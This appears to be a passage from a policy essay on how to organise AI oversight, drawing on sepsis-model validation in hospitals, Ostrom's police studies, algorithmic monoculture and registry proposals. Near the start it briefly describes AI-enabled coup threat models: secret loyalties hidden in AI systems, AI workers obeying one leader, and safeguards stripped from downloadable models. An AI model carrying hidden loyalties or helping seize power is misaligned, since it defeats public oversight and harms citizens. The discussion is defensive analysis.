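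Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the point in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), another Forethought study. They worry about AI workers loyal to one leader, loyalties that a developer has hidden in a system, and a small group with exclusive access to the most powerful abilities, such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A single project is most exposed to the third risk, since no outsider would have comparable abilities.

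Oil offers a rough test because a government that lives on oil revenue needs its taxpayers less, much as a ruler with AI workers would need officials less. The political scientist Michael Ross found that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and did not find that growing dependence on oil or minerals made them more authoritarian. Norway, whose institutions were already strong when the oil money arrived, became rich without becoming less democratic. Oil revenue replaces only taxes, but AI could also replace the people who would enforce a leader's orders, so the oil evidence probably understates the danger from AI.

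Other people's consent isn't always a check on leaders either. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The staff used their leverage against the board that was supposed to oversee him. AI companies may be among the first employers to depend less on such staff. Amodei (2026) writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at the major ones.

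The argument is strong against AI that obeys one leader without limits, but much weaker against predictable AI in general. A soldier who reliably refuses unlawful orders is predictable, and so is an AI system that reliably refuses to help with a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend building in such refusals and testing for hidden loyalties. Both depend on legibility, because outsiders must be able to read the rules a system follows and check that its developer has not added secret ones. Competition alone doesn't solve the problem, since a leader refused by one company's system may be able to buy another's.

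Governments still need people for almost everything that involves force. The AI agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested often succeeded at a task in one run and failed in the next, and agents that inconsistent would make poor replacements for an army. The danger grows as agents become more reliable, which is also a goal of safety researchers.

### What open-weight models do to a central scheme

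Any plan to control a few developers has to account for models that anyone can download. In late 2026 the best of them were some months behind the best closed models. Many come from China, and Parekh reports that Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China.

Suppose American officials block a new model on 1 January because it is too good at finding flaws in software, and a downloadable model of similar ability comes out in July. The officials could not switch off the downloadable model, and users could remove its safeguards with some further training. The block would have given defenders six months to fix the flaws, which may be well worth having, but it would not have kept the ability away from people who want to misuse it.

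Restrictions on the leading developers might widen the gap between them and open-weight developers. Parekh reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better tools for detecting misuse. If open-weight developers learn partly by imitating the leaders' products, they will have less to imitate during such pauses. How much they rely on imitation is unclear, and the accusations against Chinese companies remain unproven.

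To close the gap, governments would have to control the publication of weights as well as training. The law would then cover many more people than the half-dozen companies that supporters of licensing have in mind. Governments would also need China's cooperation, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Without it, a government could only try to stop its own citizens from downloading and running the files, which would require something closer to Bostrom's surveillance than to a bank inspection.

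Such controls would also hurt small suppliers most. On a podcast in July, Sacks argued that labelling Chinese models as stolen would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem", as ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reports. He named two American start-ups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, that had further trained Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own data, so neither had to pay to train a large model from scratch. If the law barred such models, those firms would have to rent a model from one of the few licensed companies or spend a very large sum training their own.

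## Hospitals checking their own AI

Under licensing, officials would judge a model once for everyone. But the same model can work well in one hospital and badly in another. The best-documented example in the United States is a program that predicts sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. One in three patients who die in a hospital has sepsis. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before doctors notice sepsis.

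### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the electronic health records that more than half of American hospitals use. It built its first sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Every 15 minutes the model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100, and each hospital chose the score that would set off an alarm. Hundreds of hospitals used it.

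Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Researchers who tested Epic's model on nearly 40,000 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital got 0.63. The model flagged almost one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. It also missed two thirds of the cases.

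The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to two choices Epic made. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and hospitals bill in different ways. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a doctor acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict the cases doctors had already spotted, at about the time they spotted them. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis that isn't the meaningful one for patients.

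Results varied a great deal between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, collected the outside tests of Epic's models. Across 11 tests of the sepsis model, the AUROC ran from 0.54 to 0.72. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Epic's other models also did worse outside, though sometimes only slightly:

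| What the model predicts | Epic's AUROC | Pooled AUROC in outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
| Sudden deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Death (end-of-life care index) | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022 and let each hospital retrain it on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. The old model ran silently for comparison. The new model did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84.

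The four sites still had to set the alarm at very different scores to catch 60% of their sepsis cases, as the table shows.

| Health system | AUROC | Alarm score needed | Share of flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

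If a national certificate had fixed the alarm threshold at 37, which suits Emory, Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and its staff could not have learned this from the certificate. The model also cannot give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases began before a reliable score was available, compared with 10% at Emory. The difference depends partly on how fast a hospital's laboratory works, which no test of the software would reveal.

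The model did worst at Michigan and Oregon, which are large referral centres with complicated patients. A certificate based on their results would have understated how well the model works at a community hospital, and one based on MetroHealth's results would have overstated how well it works at Michigan.

An outside test is still worth having. A single independent laboratory could have found the problem with Epic's definition of sepsis before hundreds of hospitals installed the first version of the model.

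### Testing a model on your own patients

Local validation means testing an AI system on the data and in the setting where people will use it. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report a local validation of Epic's new model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts group of nine hospitals that had not yet decided whether to switch the model on.

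The group had trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, so they tested it on encounters from March to August 2024 to avoid overlap. They included nearly every adult who came in, even the two thirds whom the emergency department sent home. Testing only on admitted patients would have given a different result, because it is harder to pick out sepsis among people who are all ill. After dropping stays of under an hour, they had 198,494 encounters. The model scored every patient, but doctors never saw the scores, so it could not influence the treatment it was predicting.

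Next they compared the scores with which patients developed sepsis, using three official definitions. The definition common in research gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89. The one Medicare uses to judge hospitals gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and the one the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. They also checked whether the model identified sepsis before doctors suspected it. When they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a lactate test, an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis, the AUROC under the research definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

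A low alarm threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. At a threshold of 9, the model caught 82% of cases, typically about three and a half hours early, and flagged 21% of all encounters. That came to about 42,000 alarms, or more than 200 a day across the nine hospitals, and about 37,000 of them were false. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at a threshold of 18.

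How many alarms are correct depends on how common sepsis is. If p is the share of patients who get it, s the share of those cases that the alarm catches, and r the share of other patients it flags by mistake, then

share of alarms that are correct = ps / (ps + (1 − p)r)

At Mass General Brigham, 2.9% of patients had the condition. The model caught 82.4% of them and raised false alarms for 19.3% of the other patients, so about 11% of its alarms would be correct. The group includes two critical access hospitals, the American term for very small, remote hospitals, where only 0.9% of patients had the condition. If the model's detection and false alarm rates were the same there, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct. A nurse who has to answer more than 25 alarms to find one case may well stop answering them.

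The last step is watching for drift, the change in a model's accuracy as patients, equipment or habits change. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the accuracy every week and found no drift over a period of less than six months. Accuracy gets harder to measure once the alarms are on, because an alarm may lead a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the research definition of sepsis depends partly on those orders. Wong and colleagues warn that the model could then look accurate because doctors were following it.

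Small hospitals have too few cases to measure a model's accuracy precisely. The two critical access hospitals had 102 cases between them, about 51 each. If the model catches 82% of a hospital's 51 cases, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from 72 to 93%. Cutting the margin to five points would take some 220 cases, or two years, and by then the hospital might have a new version of the model. The whole group had enough cases for a margin of one point. A small hospital needs as many cases as a large one for the same precision, so local validation is a fixed cost, much like the applicant-ranking firm's file.

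### Which hospitals test

The federal health technology office, ONC, asks hospitals about AI testing in a yearly survey with the American Hospital Association. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their records. The table shows how many of those hospitals had tested their models.

| Type of test | Tested at least a few models | Tested all or most models | All or most, a year earlier |
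|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 63% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 44% |

The trend is good, but the figures are probably too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, about half of those invited replied, and 15% of users did not know whether anyone had tested for accuracy. The survey also counts tests on data from the hospital "or health system", according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. A 20-bed hospital in a large chain can therefore truthfully answer yes even if its own patients made up a tiny part of the test data.

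Larger hospitals, city hospitals, members of chains and Epic's customers were more likely to test AI for accuracy and bias. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that, in a study of the 2023 survey, well-resourced health systems also tested much more than rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas. Use of predictive AI was just as uneven in 2024, when 86% of hospitals in chains used it, against 37% of independent ones.

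The 2025 survey covers use but has not yet produced figures on testing. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that, after adjusting for size, finances and location, belonging to a chain raised a hospital's chance of using predictive AI by 24 percentage points, and having Epic's records system raised it by 21. Three quarters of hospitals with predictive AI got at least some of it from the company that supplied their records system. Hospitals in chains were also 43 percentage points more likely to build their own.

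The share of hospitals using generative AI, such as software that writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient, rose from 32% to 77% in a year. These tools are harder to validate than a sepsis score because a written note has no later outcome to compare it with.

A legal duty to test every model locally would therefore be easiest for hospitals that already do it. An independent rural hospital would have to pay for testing out of a small budget, give up AI, join a chain or trust its records company. Joining a chain would centralize hospital care, and trusting the records company would centralize its suppliers. The surveys show which hospitals would have to add the most testing, but they don't show that this centralization is happening, since wealthy chains may just be better at both buying and testing AI.

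### The laboratories that never opened

Shared laboratories looked like a way to spread that cost. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024), an article in the medical journal JAMA, proposed a network that would test AI models before hospitals bought them and keep assessing them afterwards. The proposal's backers led the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit whose founders include Duke, Stanford, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo Clinic. By November 2024 CHAI had more than 3,000 members, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). It planned about 30 laboratories across the country, to cover different kinds of patients.

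The Biden administration liked the idea, partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacked the staff to do the work. Two senior health officials were non-voting members of CHAI's board. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that Republican lawmakers warned the FDA in June 2024 against handing its work to organizations that excluded small businesses from their governance. The venture fund a16z argued that Google, Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic would gain control over which products reached the market. If medical centres ran the laboratories, a start-up might also have to show its model to an institution that was developing a competing one. Both officials left the board in July 2024.

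In October 2025, Deputy Health Secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA Commissioner Marty Makary attacked CHAI in a newspaper article. They accused the Biden administration of "regulatory outsourcing", Gizmodo reports. O'Neill told Politico "They don't speak for us" and called CHAI a potential cartel that could pressure start-ups to join, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review. Microsoft and Amazon then left CHAI.

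CHAI had dropped the plan by then. When about 80 people from member organizations met in October 2024, they were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be, who would pay and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Early in 2025, one of the country's richest hospitals told CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, that overseeing a handful of models already cost it millions of dollars a year. After similar conversations with other hospitals, CHAI decided to help them oversee the models they already used instead of testing models before purchase. Anderson says doctors and nurses were more interested in monitoring after installation, and he now calls the laboratories a misstep.

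The fear of capture was reasonable, given who founded and paid for CHAI. But no national network ever judged a start-up's product, so nobody knows whether the laboratories would have favoured their owners. Closing them did not make the market more open. A hospital that cannot test a start-up's model, and has no laboratory to test it, has good reason to use whatever AI comes with its records system. The draft Great American AI Act would use private verifiers for frontier models, and the same objection could apply to them.

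In one small project that may offer a way round the rivalry, the company BeeKeeper AI runs suppliers' heart failure models in a secure environment, on anonymized patient data from two medical schools, Icahn and Morehouse. The American Heart Association is setting up a laboratory for heart and related conditions with the company Dandelion Health. Other organizations have started certification programmes, and in February 2026 CHAI asked its partner companies to stop calling themselves CHAI-certified. The NIH, the government's medical research agency, has tried out an assurance laboratory, but for research.

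The government is now focused on increasing the use of AI. Officials described their approach as "AI-forward" at a June 2026 webinar, according to Discoveries in Health Policy (2026). In December 2025, the health department asked how to speed up the use of AI in patient care. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the government, replied that significant barriers remained for small practices. The United States currently has no national body that tests hospital AI in this way, so each hospital must run the tests itself, pay someone else to run them, or go without.

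### When everyone uses the same model

A model that passes every hospital's local test can still cause a problem if all the hospitals use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved a version of this for hiring. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the applicants with its own recruiters or buy an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's recruiters. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked applicant still available. Both firms may rationally buy the algorithm and, as a result, both hire worse people on average than if neither had.

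Suppose three applicants are worth €20,000, €10,000 and nothing to either firm. The recruiters rank the best applicant first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60%. Both make errors that follow the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of applicants it puts in the wrong order. The table gives a firm's average gain.

| | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
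|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiters | €12,415 | €12,288 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | €12,766 | €12,358 |

Each firm earns more with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both buy it. Each then earns €12,358, €57 less than if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from giving up a second opinion. If the shared algorithm wrongly ranks the best applicant last, neither firm hires that person. This happens 12.7% of the time. With separate recruiters, the second firm might catch the first one's mistake, and the best applicant goes unhired 11.6% of the time.

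A sufficiently better algorithm removes the problem. If it put the best applicant first 69% of the time, each firm would gain about €13,077. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found that sharing makes no difference for some kinds of error and helps for others. The harms in their examples are small, including a loss of about 4% in one case and a drop from 0.552 to 0.551 in another. A later analysis, *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), sets a limit on the loss in a hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Neither result measures the harm to an applicant whom every employer rejects for the same mistaken reason.

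Hospitals do not compete for sepsis patients as firms compete for recruits, so the €57 has no direct equivalent here. Patients can still lose a second opinion, though, because someone who moves between two hospitals running the same model may get the same wrong score twice. Retraining on local patients makes the errors less alike, but Epic still chooses the design, the inputs and the definition of sepsis that the model learns.

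Sharing a model also has advantages. The Michigan study was useful to hundreds of hospitals because they all ran the same software, and a supplier can correct a fault for all of them in one release. But hospitals may be slow to adopt the correction. Epic released the second version of its model in 2022, and in August 2025 more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first.

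## Small and large police departments

In the 1970s few small American police departments could afford their own crime laboratories or training schools, much as few small hospitals can now afford their own AI testing. Reformers wanted to merge the small departments. In 1973 a national commission on criminal justice recommended abolishing every department with fewer than ten full-time officers, and some proposals would have cut the number of forces in metropolitan areas by as much as 90%. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist at Indiana University who later won the Nobel memorial prize in economics for her work on shared resources, spent much of the decade testing whether larger forces did better.

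### What the reformers wanted

*Community, Public Services and Responsiveness* (Ostrom, 1974) describes the reformers' ideal as a large force of trained career officers with a clear chain of command. The reformers hoped such a force would end the corruption of older city forces, and they assumed that policing, like water supply, gets cheaper with size.

New York's police department was already large and hierarchical, with a 400-page rulebook. When John McNamara surveyed its patrolmen, 80% of those with field experience agreed that nobody could always follow the rules to the letter and still do the job efficiently. Yet 55% of those with two years' service agreed that a patrolman should never deviate from them, for his own good. Many thought it safest to do little, since officers who went looking for problems tended to get into trouble with their supervisors. This resembled the work-to-rule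 strikes Scott describes, except that the strikers meant to slow production and the officers meant to protect themselves. The rulebook did not prevent corruption either. The Knapp Commission, which investigated the force in the early 1970s, found it at every level.

The case against small forces rested on little evidence. In *On Righteousness, Evidence, and Reform*, Ostrom reviewed the commissions' reports and found that a 1967 presidential task force had mostly listed departments and how few officers they had. For its account of Nashville, the task force relied on the chief of the large metropolitan force, who said that small-town police usually passed their calls to his department. Researchers later asked residents of one of those towns, Berry Hill, who policed them, and 98 of 106 named only Berry Hill's police. In the city neighbourhood next door, 15% said that Berry Hill policed them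 too. The researchers rode along with Berry Hill's police and found that the town's officers routinely patrolled across the boundary and sometimes answered the big force's calls when its cars left the streets for roll call.

### Three towns next to Indianapolis

Indianapolis merged its government with the surrounding county's in 1970, but some towns kept their own police, according to Reason's *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*. Three of them, Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence, had 12,000 to 16,000 residents each and forces of 18 to 25 officers. The Indianapolis force had more than 1,100 officers and served nearly 500,000 people. Ostrom's team paired each town with a city neighbourhood just across the boundary that had similar incomes and housing.

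The researchers judged the police by surveying residents, because each force records crime in its own way and may change its methods once the records are used to judge it. For example, a detective can raise the share of solved crimes by offering a suspect a lighter charge for admitting to several old burglaries. The survey asked residents whether they had been victims of crime, whether the police had helped, how fast officers came and whether they followed up. It then asked residents to rate the service.

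*Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) reports that the city force did no better than any of the three small forces on any measure. City residents were victims of crime more often, got help less often, waited longer for it and were less likely to call their police outstanding.

Indianapolis spent $21.33 per resident on police across the whole city, but the team estimated that it spent only about $10.72 per resident in the three neighbourhoods. The towns spent $12.76 per resident, 19% more than Indianapolis spent in those neighbourhoods, and their residents got a better service. The comparison therefore doesn't show which kind of force used its money better.

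Other researchers repeated the study in Grand Rapids and Nashville and got the same result. In each matched pair, the small and large forces stopped residents about equally often, so leniency does not explain the small forces' good ratings.

Phoenix and East Chicago Heights, two poor Black villages outside Chicago, were a harder test for small departments. Their full-time officers earned about $4,800 a year and had little formal training, and most of Phoenix's officers worked part-time. Chicago's patrolmen earned at least $9,600 a year, and its recruits trained for 31 weeks. Ostrom and Whitaker's *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness* compared the villages with three similar Chicago neighbourhoods, using seven questions about residents' experiences with the police and eight about their opinions of them. The villages did better on seven of the 15 questions and about the same on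 the other eight.

Each village spent about $40,000 a year on police, while Chicago spent about $573,000 in each neighbourhood, 14 times as much. Later papers by the team call this a per-person ratio, which is right only if the villages and neighbourhoods had similar populations. The comparison also leaves out the investigations and laboratory work that the county sheriff did for the villages. Even so, the villages' police cost far less, and residents rated them at least as highly.

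### The smallest forces were not always the best

In 1972 the team surveyed 44 neighbourhoods around St. Louis, this time with forces of many sizes. The table shows the share of neighbourhoods in each group that did better than average.

| Better than average on | Up to 10 officers (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
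| Residents helped by police | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| Police seen as coming very quickly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
| Police rated outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Police seen as treating everyone equally | 78% | 46% | 45% |
| Few residents know someone police mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Adding or removing one neighbourhood changes the figures in the outer columns by about ten points, so only the large gaps mean much. Mid-sized forces did much better on speed and help. A national survey that the 1967 commission had itself paid for gave a similar result. Ostrom and Parks combined the answers of about 2,000 people in 109 cities with the size of each city and found that ratings were slightly lower in larger cities. There were signs, though, that the best-rated forces served around 20,000 people in suburbs and around 100,000 in central cities.

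### Why a laboratory gains from scale and a patrol doesn't

Ostrom (1976), in *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale*, explains the results by treating police work as several products. A crime laboratory has expensive equipment, so its fixed cost F is large in the average cost formula, F/q + c. If a laboratory costs $500,000 a year to run and each test uses $20 of materials, a town running its own laboratory for 100 tests a year would pay $5,020 per test, while a state running 50,000 tests would pay $30. Ostrom thought that even a whole metropolitan area might have too few cases to keep a laboratory fully used. Training also benefits from scale, and homicide investigation may too, because detectives need many cases to become good at it.

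Patrol costs are nearly all c, because departments spent 80 to 90% of their budgets on staff and need twice as many officers to run twice as many patrols. Larger forces also need more layers of supervision. If every eight officers need a supervisor, and every eight supervisors need another, a force with 512 patrol officers has 73 people above them, while the chief of a force of nine can patrol too. Information from patrol officers can get lost at each layer. Police also depend on residents to report crimes and describe suspects, and Ostrom expected people to do this less readily in a large city.

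Her team then surveyed how police divided this work in 80 metropolitan areas of under 1.5 million people, which excluded the largest, such as New York. *Evaluating the Organization of Service Delivery* (Ostrom, Parks and Whitaker, 1976) reports 1,454 agencies that patrolled, controlled traffic or investigated crimes, but only 213 that trained recruits and 83 that ran crime laboratories. Nearly half the laboratories belonged to state agencies. Small towns had mostly not built wasteful laboratories of their own, contrary to what the reformers supposed.

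Forces with ten or fewer officers assigned almost all of them to patrol, compared with 56% in forces of more than 150. The large forces had only about a fifth of their patrol officers on the street at 10 p.m. That is 11% of all their officers, close to the one in eight that the team measured directly. Forces with five to 20 officers had a fifth to a quarter of all their officers on the street. In *Policing Metropolitan America* (1977), Ostrom and her co-authors calculate that towns with five to ten officers had fewer than 2,400 residents for each officer on the street, while cities with over 150 had more than 4,200.

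They warn that this does not show that small forces protect people better. An experiment in Kansas City supports their caution. From 1972 to 1973, the Police Foundation, a research group, had the police there stop routine patrols in some areas and at least double them in others. It found no significant difference in crime or in residents' fear of it.

### How overlapping forces shared the work

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one officer on duty at all times takes more than four full-time officers, even without allowing for holidays. A quarter of the forces that patrolled had three or fewer full-time officers. Many small towns therefore patrolled from eight in the morning until midnight and left the night to the county sheriff. State police took the motorways and local police the other roads. Where several agencies investigated crimes in the same place, they usually planned the work together,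 and Ostrom and colleagues found very little real duplication.

About nine in ten agencies gave or received emergency help across their boundaries, and half of those that did both had no formal agreement. Large agencies were less likely to take part. Reformers had also worried that a suspect could escape by crossing a town line, but 30 states let at least some local officers continue a chase anywhere in the state.

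Ostrom wanted to keep this mixture and add to it, for example with squads of detectives from several forces for major cases. She argued that the government that pays for a service need not be the one that provides it. A county could collect the tax and let towns run the patrols. A town can also pay the county, as Pontiac, Michigan, did in 2011 when it hired the county sheriff to police its 60,000 residents.

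### Where the studies are weak

Matching streets by income and housing does not account for why people live there. Someone who cares a lot about local services may choose Speedway over the city neighbourhood across the road, and may also lock the door more carefully and think better of the police. The Indianapolis comparison also cannot separate the effect of a force's size from the effect of local control, because the towns' forces were both small and controlled by residents.

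The city's low spending in its quiet neighbourhoods may also have been a sensible choice. A city-wide force can send officers where crime is worst, while a well-off town with its own police doesn't share its money with poorer areas. Ostrom's idea of a county-wide tax would address this, but the well-off towns would have to agree to it.

Ratings depend on more than what the police do. Ostrom and Whitaker cite a Milwaukee study in which the police's reputation in Black neighbourhoods was so bad that good experiences did not lead to correspondingly good ratings. Questions about experiences are less exposed to this problem, and in Chicago the answers favoured the villages on only three of the seven.

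The most serious objection is that small forces can hide misconduct. Critics at the time feared that close ties between officers and residents would lead to corruption and uneven enforcement. One of the two Chicago villages had long had a reputation as a speed trap, and until recently traffic fines had paid for most of its police. In St. Louis, residents served by the large forces were the least likely to know someone the police had mistreated.

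Policing was much worse in Ferguson, a suburb of about 21,000 people in the same metropolitan area. Its department had about 54 officers, a size that had done well in Ostrom's survey. In 2015 the US Department of Justice found that Ferguson officers routinely violated residents' constitutional rights, and that Black residents suffered most. City officials had pressed officers to write more tickets and expected fines and fees to bring in 23% of general revenue. Small departments can also end up with officers whom other departments have fired. Ben Grunwald and John Rappaport studied such officers in Florida and found that they tended to move to smaller agencies with less money.

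Ostrom replied in 1976 that some of the worst corruption had occurred in the largest forces, and that where there is more than one agency, an outside one can investigate. In a single force, the people who receive complaints may be involved in the corruption. Ferguson partly supports this. Federal investigators exposed misconduct by its police, but they came only after an officer had killed Michael Brown, an unarmed teenager, and weeks of protest had followed.

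### What happened after later mergers

Indianapolis merged its city police with the county sheriff's patrols in 2007. Brookings' *Details Will Determine If Mergers Help* (2004) reports the mayor's forecast that the wider plan, which covered more than policing, would save $35 million a year and avoid at least $20 million in costs. An audit later found negligible savings on management, while overtime, Social Security and pay rises had increased staff costs, according to a local television report quoted in Indiana Policy Review's *The Outstater* (2014), a column hostile to such mergers. The 1973 commission had itself warned that merged forces may have to raise all salaries to match the better-paid force. Speedway, Beech Grove and Lawrence still have their own police.

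Scotland merged its eight police forces into one in 2013, and practice became more uniform almost at once. The new force extended to the Highlands a policy of letting specialist officers carry handguns on ordinary duties, and people there were startled to see armed police at minor incidents. After protests, the force restricted the practice in October 2014.

The economists Sebastian Blesse and André Diegmann studied the closure of many small police stations in the German state of Baden-Württemberg and found that car thefts and burglaries rose afterwards. This is evidence about how close police are to residents rather than about the size of departments.

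Governments have found it hard to bring police and residents closer together from the centre. American governments have promoted community policing, in which officers work closely with residents, since the 1980s. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* (2016) describes the results as generally ineffective and often unsustainable, and attributes this to the way federal, state and local agencies interact. Another explanation is that closeness matters less than Ostrom thought. *Community Policing on American Indian Reservations* argues that her early work doesn't make clear why neighbourhood policing does better, and that a small force can also put its own interests first.

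### Laboratory work and patrol work in AI oversight

For AI, the police studies suggest that the right size of overseer depends on whether a task needs scale or closeness to the people who use the system. Testing whether a frontier model can help someone make a weapon is laboratory work that takes rare experts, secure rooms and a lot of computing power. The result holds for every copy of the model, so repeating the test in each town would be a waste. Training auditors also benefits from scale, as does collecting reports of failures, because a fault that appears once in each of 50 hospitals looks like bad luck until somebody sees all 50 reports.

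Noticing that nurses have stopped answering an alarm is more like patrol. It mostly takes staff time on the ward, and it depends on nurses being willing to admit that they ignore the alarm. An engineer who reads an applicant-ranking program's unusual cases every week does the same kind of work. A national office could hire more people for it, but they would need as much time on each ward or program as local staff do, and would start out knowing less.

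Some tasks need both specialists and local data. Checking a sepsis model at a small hospital, for example, takes statisticians the hospital cannot afford and data from its own patients. Several hospitals could cut the cost by sharing statisticians, as police departments shared detectives through the major case squads Ostrom described. But a small hospital would still have too few sepsis cases for a precise result.

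## Oversight shared among several bodies

The police forces Ostrom studied shared laboratories and detectives but ran their own patrols. Several people have proposed similar arrangements for AI. The proposals differ in what they leave open and who pays.

| Design | Same for everyone | Left open | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of frontier models | What developers must tell the government | How they build and test their models | Government runs the registry, developers file and buyers check |
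| Regulatory market | The result that AI companies must achieve | The private regulators' methods, and which regulator a company picks | AI companies, through fees |
| California's SB 813 | Who counts as a state-designated verifier | Whether a company hires one | Companies that want an assessment |
| Nested oversight | A few basic rules and limits on dangerous abilities | Conditions set by professional bodies, insurers and buyers | Members, policyholders and customers |
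| Oakland's privacy commission | The city's duty to review surveillance technology before buying it | Whether a particular purchase is worthwhile | The city, with volunteers doing the work |

### A registry that asks only for disclosure

Hadfield proposed the registry in July 2023 with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly. A developer that wanted to offer a frontier model in a country would tell the government how much computing power and data it used, how many parameters the model has, where the data came from, which tests it ran and what it knows about the model's abilities and risks. The developer would not have to pass any test. The government would keep the answers confidential, as it does with tax records, and the registry's staff would use them to learn what the industry was building.

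The proposal set its first threshold just above GPT-4, the largest model available at the time, because officials knew nothing about models beyond that point, whether or not those models were dangerous.

Hadfield modelled the buyers' duty to check registration on employers' duty to check whether a new worker may legally work in the country. Software could run this check automatically each time it calls a model. A government with few inspectors could then reach foreign developers through their customers. The government could also stop sales quickly. If one developer disclosed a dangerous ability that its rivals had not yet tested for, officials could suspend registrations while they investigated.

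The power to suspend models could centralize far more than disclosure requirements do. Filing a disclosure leaves officials little to decide, but suspending a model requires judgement, and in Hadfield's brief account the risks need only be "significant enough". A company that depends on one model could lose its product overnight, while a company with several could switch its customers to another.

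The registry is weakest against free downloads, which have no seller and often no business customer to penalize. Hadfield noted that open-weight models were then too small to qualify as frontier models, but the best of them are now only months behind the frontier. *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, cites an estimate that removing the safety guardrails from even the biggest model of its time cost around $200. Someone who does this at home has no registration for a regulator to revoke.

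Hadfield would also register AI agents, which can sign contracts and spend money for their users, so that a person cheated by one knows whom to sue. Companies are already registered, so a supplier with an unpaid bill can look up the company's legal address instead of tracing its shareholders. This kind of legibility spreads enforcement among many people, because anyone with a claim can go to court without first persuading a regulator to act.

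### Private regulators in competition

Officials can learn from a registry what exists, but not what to require. For that, Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets. The government sets a required outcome, such as driverless cars crashing less often than human drivers. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which works out its own tests and procedures for achieving that outcome. Every AI company covered must sign up with one. A company in good standing with its private regulator is in good standing with the government, which concentrates on supervising the regulators and can take away their licences.

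Hadfield's main reason is that nobody yet knows how to test these systems well. Finding out will take a lot of research, and she thinks private investors are more likely than governments to pay for it. Elected governments would still decide how much risk is acceptable, a decision the EU has largely left to its standards committees.

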